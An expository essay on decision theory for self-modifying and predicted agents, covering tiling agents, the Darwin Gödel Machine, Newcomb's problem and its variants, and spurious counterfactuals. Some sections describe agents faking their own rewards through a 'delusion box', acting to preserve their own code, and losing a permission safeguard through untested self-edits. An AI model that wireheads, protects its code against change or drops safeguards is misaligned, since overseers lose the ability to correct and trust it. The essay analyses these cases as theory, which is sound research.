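An agent could protect itself against bad changes by requiring a proof before each one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its code only after it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility. This would also help someone reading the code to predict the agent, because they would know that every later version had met this requirement.

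Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the simplest way of building such an agent runs into a problem with self-reference:

1. The agent performs an act only if it can prove that the act is safe.
2. Its successor will follow the same rule and use the same axioms.
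3. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that its acts will be safe. It knows that the successor will have a proof for each one, so it needs to show that if an act is provably safe, it really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this about an act only if it can already prove that the act is safe.

The agent would have to check all its successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out things the agent can't.

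One way round this is to give the successor weaker axioms. An agent can approve a successor if one of its own axioms says that the successor's proofs are reliable. But the successor then needs still weaker axioms for its own successor, so an agent that starts with ten such axioms can approve only ten generations. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that an agent whose reasoning about its successors is too weak will reject obviously good changes, while one whose reasoning is too powerful may become inconsistent and approve obviously bad ones.

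Another approach is to reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They define one version of an agent as trusting another if, given the chance, the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second. They then look for conditions under which an agent trusts all its later versions.

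Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to everything it might observe. If its payoff depends only on its effective policy, then for any policy that involves rewriting, another behaves the same way without rewriting and earns the same amount, so the agent never has to rewrite itself. The mother's offer of lunch breaks the assumption about payoff because she rewards the change itself.

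A real agent can't plan for every situation in advance. If it chooses one response at a time, it may fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability r, pressing red is worth 5r and pressing green is worth 10(1 - r), so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself to always press green.

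Demski and colleagues assume that there are no such traps and that each self-modification changes only one response. The agent has to know how good its later self's choice will be, but not what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as sketches and consider the assumptions too strong for realistic agents.

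### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a working system that replaces proof with testing. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it selects some of them to edit their own code, tests the new versions, and adds the successful ones to the archive. A version can therefore produce new descendants many rounds later, even if other branches have outperformed it. The agents can't change the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive.

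A reader who has the first agent's code and these fixed rules can't work out what a distant descendant's code will be, because a language model writes the edits and the reader doesn't have its answers. The reader can predict the direction of change, since the system keeps versions that do well on its tests, but can predict little about behaviour the tests don't cover. Suppose the first agent asks for permission before it deletes a file. If no test involves deleting files, a descendant could lose this safeguard without scoring any lower.

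The code of some other systems is an even less reliable guide to their behaviour. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Reading its code just before it starts isn't enough to predict its behaviour, because the code may change before it finishes.

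### Readers that can write

A reader may also be able to change the code. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents whose code is part of an environment that can both read and alter it. They compared four agents modelled on AIXI, the ideally intelligent agent:

- The reinforcement-learning agent tries to get as much reward as possible.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a fixed goal, preferably soon.
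- The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can.

Ring and Orseau first gave each agent a "delusion box", which lets the agent alter its observations before receiving them. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure it has one. The goal-seeking agent fakes the observations that count as success, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it made up.

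Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to change the code. At each step, the agent outputs an action and a proposal for its own next version, and the environment returns the version that will actually run. In one case they analyse, the only alternative to the original agent is a "simpleton", a program that always does the same thing and sets the delusion box to output 0. The reinforcement-learning agent gets the full reward unless the environment turns it into the simpleton. If it knows how its environment works, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The prediction-seeking agent behaves similarly. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than rigorous theorems, but the results show that an environment that can read and edit code can make agents with very different code act alike.

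The possibility of an edit can be enough to change an agent's behaviour. Suppose the environment deletes a survival-seeking agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it will never find out if the environment later stops deleting it.

A reader that can't edit the code may be able to get the agent to do it by offering a reward. Suppose the reader promises the reinforcement-learning agent a reward of 1 at every step if it turns itself into the simpleton. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead and otherwise expects an average reward of 0.6 would get a total of 100 instead of 60. If a broken promise would leave it with nothing, it should accept only when it is more than 60% sure that the reader will keep the promise. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the reward and would lose its ability to investigate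 the world, so it has good reason to refuse. An agent that accepts becomes trivial to predict, but only because the offer led it to replace its code with an easily predicted program.

An environment can also influence an agent by changing its memory. Orseau and Ring (2012) show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that in some such environments an agent can act optimally only by behaving truly at random. If stored data counts as part of the program, as it does for Howard, changing the memory also edits the code.

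A prediction is supposed to depend on what the agent will do, but a reader who can edit the code may change the agent to fit the prediction. For example, a reader who can't predict the contrarian agent could delete the line that makes it do the opposite and then predict the edited version, but would learn nothing about what the original program would have done. If Alice can rewrite Bob's robot, another lender who reads its code also has to predict whether and how Alice will change it.

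A perfect record of predictions is weak evidence that a predictor understands agents if it can also rewrite them. In Newcomb's problem, such a predictor could always predict that the agent will take both boxes, leave the opaque box empty, and edit the agent to make sure it does. All its predictions would be correct, and it would never pay out more than $1,000.

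## What should an agent choose when a predictor has read its code?

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor reads an agent's code, puts either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque box, and leaves. The agent then runs, with its code unchanged, and must take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works out what three kinds of agent would do if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

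### Three ways to calculate

A CDT agent chooses only by the effects of its actions. Its choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so it uses the same probability p that the box is full for both options. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars, so the agent takes both whatever p is. A predictor can easily see this from the code, so the agent usually finds the opaque box empty and gets $11,000 on average.

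An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) takes one box because it treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, the opaque box is 1% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) considers what would happen if its decision procedure returned each possible answer. The predictor has studied that procedure, so the prediction varies with the answer. The expected payoffs are the same as for EDT, so the agent takes one box. It would do the same with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

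| | What varies with the choice | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act and its effects | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| EDT | Everything the act is evidence of | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| FDT | Everything that depends on the procedure's output | 990,000 | 11,000 |

EDT and FDT disagree when an act is evidence of something that doesn't depend on the decision procedure. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner hears that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A truthful predictor who knows the facts sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains that it sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

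If the homeowner follows EDT, she pays, because paying would prove that she has no termites. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while people who would refuse lose $10,000. Agents that follow CDT or FDT refuse.

### One function in two places

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that are both adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators may have different designs, but if they work properly, both show 7336, and neither causes the other to show it. In the same way, a predictor that runs the agent's code and the agent itself compute the same function, so the function's output determines both the prediction and the act.

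With a perfect predictor, the whole of Newcomb's problem fits into a short program:

```
def newcomb(agent):
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == "one" else 0
    if agent() == "one":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The program runs `agent` twice, first to make the prediction and then to make the choice. If `agent` is deterministic and gets the same inputs both times, `newcomb` returns 1,000,000 when `agent` takes one box and 1,000 when it takes both, so it can't return 1,001,000. CDT compares the two options by changing the result of the second call while keeping the result of the first, whereas FDT changes both results.

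Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), the *Journal of Philosophy* version of the theory, assumes that all copies of a function would give the same result even in hypothetical cases. No signal has to travel back in time, but the link must be more than a coincidence. If both calculators happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris wouldn't change the colour of the one in Tokyo. The link is weaker when the predictor is imperfect, but it still exists.

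FDT requires the agent to reason about its fixed code returning an answer that it doesn't return. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and they call this gap the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post, argues that a CDT agent may also have a reason to take one box if the predictor runs its code. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to being the simulated copy. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the real agent, taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000. An agent that cares about the real agent's money should therefore take one box if s is above about 1 in 1,000. The argument doesn't apply to a predictor that proves what the program will do without running it.

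### The boxes are already full or empty

Defenders of CDT reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both boxes. They accept that agents that take one box end up richer, but argue that this is only because the predictor rewards an irrational choice, and that a rational agent has no reason to regret taking both.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward irrationality. A predictor could give money only to agents that always choose the alphabetically first option. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. A program that follows FDT gets the money, and so does a program whose only line is `return "one"`. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

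In his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that defenders of CDT wouldn't accept that Newcomb's problem is fair. They would say that the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. This is a good objection to using fairness as independent support for FDT. But the argument that taking both boxes is always $1,000 better isn't neutral either, because it assumes that the agent should hold the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while the correct sum remains 7336.

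### Writing a program and choosing an act

The two sides mostly agree about which program to write. A programmer who follows CDT will write a one-boxing program for the same reason that a CDT agent rewrites itself before the predictor reads its code. The same programmer would take both boxes if they faced the choice in person.

Defenders of CDT see no inconsistency, because writing the program and taking the boxes are separate acts with different effects. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a "global" version of CDT that judges acts, dispositions and decision procedures each by their own effects. On this view, the best disposition can lead to an act that isn't the best available. Schwarz likewise accepts that an engineer might do well to build an agent that follows FDT, but doesn't think this makes the agent's choices rational.

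Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it's rational to commit yourself to taking one box, it should also be rational to act predictably as if you had. A real commitment takes foresight and can cost money, while an FDT agent gets the same benefit without either. They also point out that anyone would be glad to hear that their daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wants. It would be strange, they say, if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children.

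MacAskill answers that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would want her to follow a different theory. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), which imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. FDT's defenders reply that someone could punish the followers of any theory, which is why they consider only fair problems. But then the argument about the daughter depends on the disputed definition of fairness.

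When the agent is a program, its author can't fully separate the two questions, because the predictor would also read any line that switched the program to taking both boxes later. A programmer who believes taking both is rational therefore has to write a program that acts irrationally by that standard. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse between people with firmly held intuitions, and discusses the suggestion that the two sides have different aims.

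CDT and FDT agents still choose differently when the predictor read their code before they had any chance to prepare. The CDT agent takes both boxes, and the FDT agent takes one.

### When the agent already knows the prediction

In the trust game, once Bob's robot has the loan, it knows that Alice predicted it would repay her. It can earn $100,000 by keeping her money or $20,000 by repaying her. A robot that follows CDT keeps the money. So does one that follows EDT, because it already has the loan, so keeping the money is no longer evidence that Alice won't lend.

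A robot that follows FDT repays her. If Alice is right 99% of the time and the robot's procedure returns "repay", she lends with probability 0.99, and the robot earns 19.8 on average. If the procedure returns "keep", she lends only by mistake, and the robot earns 0.01 × 100 = 1 on average. Repaying is better as long as Alice is right more than 5/6 of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. They also apply the argument to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which an FDT agent that sees the $1,000,000 still leaves the $1,000 behind.

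Bob could also get a CDT robot to repay the loan by changing what it wants. If it values keeping its word at more than 80, repaying is the better act by CDT's standard. Schwarz prefers this approach and says he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like that almost never arise.

MacAskill's strongest example against FDT is Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right box. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

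On MacAskill's reading, FDT recommends taking the left box even though you can see the bomb in it, because if your procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the act with the best outcome when you know exactly what each act will lead to.

Abram Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that the problem must include some way of putting people into this situation, so we should judge a theory by how well its policy does across all possible outcomes, including those where the box is empty. Before the prediction, always choosing right costs $100 for certain, while always choosing left brings a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death. Choosing left is the better policy unless avoiding death is worth more than $10²⁶.

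Demski is right about the best policy, but MacAskill is asking about the best act for someone who can already see the bomb. Another commenter pointed out that the answer also depends on what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb, they would reasonably choose left. In that case, someone who sees the bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and can choose right without changing what the simulated person would have done.

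Yudkowsky and Soares also give a blackmail example, in which refusing to pay costs the agent $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000. The blackmailer threatens only agents that she expects to pay, but mistakenly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after it has been threatened. If the error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. Schwarz calls it insane to refuse when a small payment would prevent ruin, because someone who is already facing blackmail can't choose to avoid being blackmailed.

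### When the agent can calculate the prediction

An agent with more computing power than the predictor may be able to work out the prediction by running the predictor before it chooses. The opaque box is full if the prediction is "one box" and empty if it is "both", and in either case taking both boxes gains the agent an extra $1,000. But the predictor may be able to see from the code that the agent will reason this way. It then leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't have run the predictor might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

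*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, an online post, quotes a description of this problem by Gary Drescher and credits Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model. Slepnev called it "agent simulates predictor" in a 2011 post. The agent has four possible policies:

| If it calculates "one box" | If it calculates "both" | Which prediction would be correct? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | One box | $1,000,000 |
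| Takes one | Takes both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | Neither | Depends on the predictor's mistake |
| Takes both | Takes both | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The third policy is that of the contrarian agent discussed earlier. The first is the safest. To follow it, the agent has to ignore the result of its own calculation, which it can do by choosing a policy before it looks at the result.

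The post also gives the agent and the predictor different proof systems. One uses Peano arithmetic with no limit on proof length. The other has a length limit but uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the first act for which it finds such a proof.

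Suppose first that the agent has the stronger axioms:

1. The agent can prove that the predictor's system proves only true statements.
2. It can also prove that the predictor will be able to follow the agent's whole calculation, since that calculation is finite.
3. It can therefore prove that the prediction will match its act, so taking one box leads to $1,000,000.
4. It can't prove that any act leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills it.

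Now suppose the predictor has the stronger axioms. The agent can't prove that these axioms are reliable, but it can follow the predictor's finite search step by step and find out what is in the opaque box. Whatever it finds, it can prove that taking both boxes adds $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor proves this in advance and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent therefore does better when it can prove that the predictor is reliable than when it can only calculate the prediction. A commenter suggested that taking both boxes might be right in the second case, because the agent's axioms don't guarantee that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the agent would still have done better to commit to taking one box.

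### When the predictor reads a different program

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes an "anti-Newcomb" problem in *Identity and quining in UDT*. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related to FDT. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value, as judged before it has observed anything. The predictor fills the opaque box if a UDT agent in the player's place would take one box, and it never looks at the player's own code. In the short program above, this means replacing the first call to `agent` with a call to `udt_agent`.

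A UDT agent faces an ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent finds the same full box, takes both and gets $1,001,000. The UDT agent can't get the extra $1,000, because if UDT agents took both boxes, the predictor would leave the opaque one empty. So the two agents have different options even though they face the same predictor, because only the UDT agent runs the program that the predictor simulates.

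Kosoy concludes that an agent should identify itself by who built it and why, as well as by its source code. If a programmer knows that the predictor will simulate a UDT agent no matter what program they submit, they should submit one that takes both boxes. Writing a one-boxing program is worthwhile only if the prediction depends on that program.

Kosoy then supposes that the predictor simulates the correct decision theory, whatever it is, and argues that an agent following this theory should take both boxes and accept $1,000. The programmer can't change what the correct theory recommends, so the opaque box will be empty whichever program they write. Commenters objected that if the correct theory recommended one box, its followers would get $1,000,000. They also pointed out that for any algorithm, someone can construct a problem in which it loses. Kosoy agreed that no theory is best in every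 problem, but said that once the simulated program is fixed, the payoff here depends only on the player's act.

Yudkowsky and Soares face the same difficulty in defining a fair problem. They imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may win. They consider this unfair to FDT, but admit they have no general way to turn such a problem into an equally unfair one for a different theory.

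### When do two programs compute the same function?

MacAskill argues that most predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance just by knowing where someone comes from. FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes in this case, because the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. Its recommendation would seem to be the same if the predictor used only the programmer's name and not the program's code.

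Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of the reason for their theory, because the intuition in favour of taking one box doesn't depend on how the predictor makes its predictions. His objection is a serious problem for anyone who takes one box whenever the predictor is accurate, but less so for someone who does it because the predictor has read the code.

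MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and leave it out wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same function if people in the foreign country use it the other way round. Nothing in the machines determines which interpretation is correct. Under some interpretation, part of the US economy might even run the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

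This worry is weaker for source code. Once people agree on a programming language and on what the outputs mean, two programs either give the same output for every input or they don't, even though no general method can always tell which. But FDT must also cover predictors that compute a different function from the agent. A predictor that searches for a proof about the agent, for example, takes a program as input and returns a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to explain when a prediction depends on the agent's function, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

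MacAskill adds that FDT's advice could change suddenly as a simple physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code with probability w and otherwise goes by the programmer's name. Taking one box then gains 1,000,000w dollars on average and gives up $1,000, so an FDT agent takes one box if w is above 0.001. The value of each option changes smoothly with w, and only the choice changes suddenly, as it does in any theory that compares expected values. This answers only part of the objection, because the calculation assumes that we already know which processes count as running the code.

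Counting too many processes as the same function can also lead to strange advice. In an example from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have a child, although he knows it would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have the child, and he ends up worse off than a man who follows CDT.

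A commenter objected that the story is contradictory if every ancestor reasoned the same way, because the first of them would have had no reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the father probably made the same choice. He also asks why an agent shouldn't suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act. This could be true, unlike a false statement about what a fixed function returns.

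Demski accepts that these problems are real but thinks they affect other decision theories too. For example, an EDT agent that is a computer program may be able to prove too much about its own actions. He also points out that many of MacAskill's cases don't require a theory of when two programs are the same. If the problem description specifies how the prediction depends on the agent's policy, the agent can compare its policies directly.

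## Is an agent's own choice evidence of what its code is?

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) describes a robot that knows its own source code, A, and has to choose between two acts, X and Y. The robot chooses X, believing that it could do Y instead. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. Because A is deterministic, it is as impossible for A to return Y on those observations as it is for 6288 and 1048 not to add up to 7336. Taylor uses this example to ask what the robot's belief could mean.

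To choose between X and Y, the robot has to compare what would happen if it did each, and one of those suppositions contradicts its code. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot may be able to prove absurd things about the act it won't take.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose that an agent can take either $5 or $10 and gets whatever it takes:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 5:
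        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent knows this program and its own. For each act, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes this act, it gets this payoff". It then takes the act with the higher recorded payoff. For simplicity, an oracle tells it whether a proof exists. The agent may still take the $5, even though there is an easy proof that taking the $10 pays 10.

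Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows how in *UDT with Known Search Order*. Suppose the first payoff the agent checks is 5 for taking the $5 and 0 for taking the $10.

1. The world's code shows that taking the $5 pays 5, so the agent records 5 for it.
2. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5. Then there is also a proof that it doesn't take the $10.
3. So there is also a proof of "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", because its first half is false.
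4. The agent checks 0 first, so it records 0 for the $10. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
5. So if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, it does take the $5. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the agent takes the $5.

Every step is valid. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is true in the logical sense, but only because the agent never takes the $10. Researchers call such a statement a spurious counterfactual.

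Step 4 works because the agent knows the order of its own search. If it checked 10 before 0, it would record 10 for the $10 and the argument would fail. Benson-Tilsen found a way to predict what an agent of this kind does from two numbers per option, the true payoff and the first payoff the agent checks. Here, ignoring ties, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it checks for the $10 is below both 5 and the first payoff it checks for the $5. An agent can also make the right choice for a bad reason. If it checks 0 first for the $5 and 3 first for the $10, it takes the $10 after wrongly recording that the $5 is worth nothing.

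Bad proofs can also come from an adviser. In Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and follows the advice if the proof is valid. The adviser looks only for a proof that taking the $5 is best. If it found one, the agent would take the $5. The claim that any other act pays no more would then be true, because the agent would take no other act. By Löb's theorem, the adviser finds its proof. A comment on *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* concludes that an adviser like this could get the agent to do anything.

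Slepnev points out that this can happen by accident. If the world program runs a long calculation before it returns the 10, the natural proof has to include that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. An agent that looks first at acts likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious one.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov, another researcher who worked on these agents, suggested a repair, which Slepnev set out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent follows three steps:

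1. If there is a proof that it won't take a certain act, it takes that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each act.
3. It takes the act with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is called "playing chicken with the universe". If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take the $10 and the proof would be wrong, which can't happen in a sound system. This also rules out the spurious counterfactual, because if Peano arithmetic proved both that taking the $10 pays 0 and that it pays 10, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent therefore finds only the natural proofs and takes the $10. In Newcomb's problem, it finds that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000, so it takes one box.

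This rule applies the contrarian agent's trick to the agent's own proofs, so the agent can never prove in advance what it will do. Benson-Tilsen complains that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The agent also relies on an oracle that no real computer has. An earlier version searched for proofs up to a length limit instead, but Slepnev objected that nothing in the world program determines what the limit should be.

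Yet Benson-Tilsen also proved that, for this class of agents, the only search order that guarantees the best act starts with the highest conceivable payoff for every act. This amounts to playing chicken, because a proof that the agent won't take an act would lead it to record the highest conceivable payoff for that act.

### The same code with a different output

Playing chicken prevents bad proofs, but it doesn't explain what "if I took the $5" means. FDT relies on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it doesn't give. The online post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* notes that changing every decision linked to the agent's, as FDT does, removes several inconsistencies but leaves one, because the agent still assumes that f(x) = b when f(x) is really a.

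If we imagine the code giving a different output, it is hard to say what else should change. Suppose the code takes the $10 because it has calculated that 10 is more than 5. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes an agent that knows it always takes the larger amount. It reasons that if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger amount, so it takes the $5. It would be more natural to keep the arithmetic and change only the final step, but then the code returns something that its own instructions rule out.

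Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible first half a counterpossible. On the orthodox view, all counterpossibles are true. "If this code took the $5, it would get a million" and "if this code took the $5, it would get nothing" are then both true, so neither helps the agent choose.

There is some reason to think the orthodox view is wrong. In *Counterpossibles in Science*, Jenny (2018) considers the validity problem, which asks whether a given sentence of logic holds under every interpretation. No program can solve it. According to Jenny, it is true that if a program could solve it, a program could also solve the halting problem, but false that if a program could solve it, a program could also decide every truth of arithmetic. Mathematicians can turn any question about halting into a question about validity, and they have proved that they can't do this for every question about arithmetic.

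Some impossible suppositions have definite consequences, at least where mathematicians have an exact way to settle what follows. Nobody has found an equally exact rule for suppositions about an agent's output. Soares and Fallenstein tried graphs and proof search in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. A graph requires somebody to specify in advance which parts of the world depend on the agent's output. An agent using proof search can find these links itself, but it may also find spurious ones.

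### Choosing without knowing the answer

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) shows how an agent could find the links. He uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor's program looks nothing like the agent's but is known to return the same answer:

```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if predictor() == "one" else 0
    if agent() == "one":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
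```

None of these programs takes any input, so the code alone fixes what each returns. An agent that looked only for calls to `agent` would think that it controls just the last three lines, and would take both boxes. Nesov's agent instead uses the fact that the two programs agree to prove two conditionals:

- If `agent` returns "one", `world` returns 1,000,000.
- If `agent` returns "both", `world` returns 1,000.

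The agent then takes one box. The conditional about taking both boxes is true only because the agent doesn't take both, but the agent can't know that before it has decided. The output of `world` was fixed all along and already depended on the agent's decision. The agent didn't know what the output was, and settled it by deciding.

Taylor calls the philosophy behind this approach counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the acts it takes and the observations it makes. The agent has options only in the sense that it doesn't yet know which act it will take.

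Taylor held this view until shortly before writing the post, but had come to see problems with it. Once the agent knows that it took one box, every conditional about taking both becomes trivially true, including the one it relied on. Someone with more computing power may have known the act beforehand, so for that person the agent never had a second option. When two parties disagree in this way about what the alternatives were, it's hard for one to judge whether the other chose well. An agent that works out its own act too early is also exposed to the five-and-ten problem again.

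### A different act means different code

Taylor's preferred answer is policy-dependent source code. Source code implements a policy, and the same code can't implement two different policies. If the robot had done Y after learning its code, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been something other than A, perhaps B. The robot's mistake was to imagine a different act while assuming its code would still be A.

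Someone reading an agent's code normally uses it to predict what the agent will do. If program A returns X, a robot running A will do X. Taylor uses the same fact to infer that a robot that does Y instead isn't running A. Both inferences are valid, so an agent's action is evidence of what its code is, even for the agent itself.

Suppose that A takes one box in Newcomb's problem and that the predictor has read A's code. The table shows what the agent should expect if it considers taking both boxes.

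| | Code in the imagined case | Prediction | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | A | One box | $1,001,000 |
| Logical counterfactual | A, with an output it can't give | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Policy-dependent source code | B | Both boxes | $1,000 |

On Taylor's view, the prediction changes because the predictor would have read B. This imagined case is consistent, and taking one box earns $999,000 more. In Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem, however, the predictor simulates a UDT agent instead of the player. Unless something else links the player's code to that simulation, the box would contain the same amount under B as under A, so the player should take both boxes.

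This consistency requires a different past. For the agent to have had code B, its programmer must have written B, and something must have led the programmer to do so. Taylor accepts this and says that the difference must eventually come down to something like different starting conditions, laws of physics or random events. Philosophers face a similar choice about human decisions. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explains that on standard theories, if you had chosen differently in a deterministic universe, either a law of nature would have been broken or the universe would have begun differently. Gallow proposes a theory that avoids both. Logical counterfactuals resemble the first option, in which a law is broken, and policy-dependent source code resembles the second.

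Taylor also argues that the agent no longer has to play chicken. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem depends on showing that A takes the $5. But when the agent considers taking the $10, it supposes that it isn't running A, so the proof doesn't show what it would get.

### Which other code?

Many different programs take both boxes. B might be A with an exception added for this one case, a program that follows CDT, or a single line that returns "both". In Newcomb's problem it doesn't matter which of these B is, because an accurate predictor would leave the opaque box empty for all of them.

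Suppose an agent's code, A, is 190 characters long and takes the $10. The agent then plays the prisoner's dilemma against a length-checking program, which cooperates only with programs of fewer than 200 characters. If the agent had taken the $5, the opponent's move would have depended on what program, B, the agent was running instead of A. If B is A with an added exception, it is probably too long and the opponent defects, but if B is some other program under 200 characters, the opponent cooperates.

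When a commenter raised this objection, Taylor agreed that the view doesn't determine the alternative code. Taylor replied that this doesn't matter in most problems, and that one can sometimes assume a particular family of programs, but that the theoretical problem remains. Another commenter suggested using a program exactly like A except for its output in the situation at hand, which Taylor accepted as one version of the idea. This version gives a definite answer more often, but in the example the agent would lose its opponent's cooperation merely because an exception takes up space.

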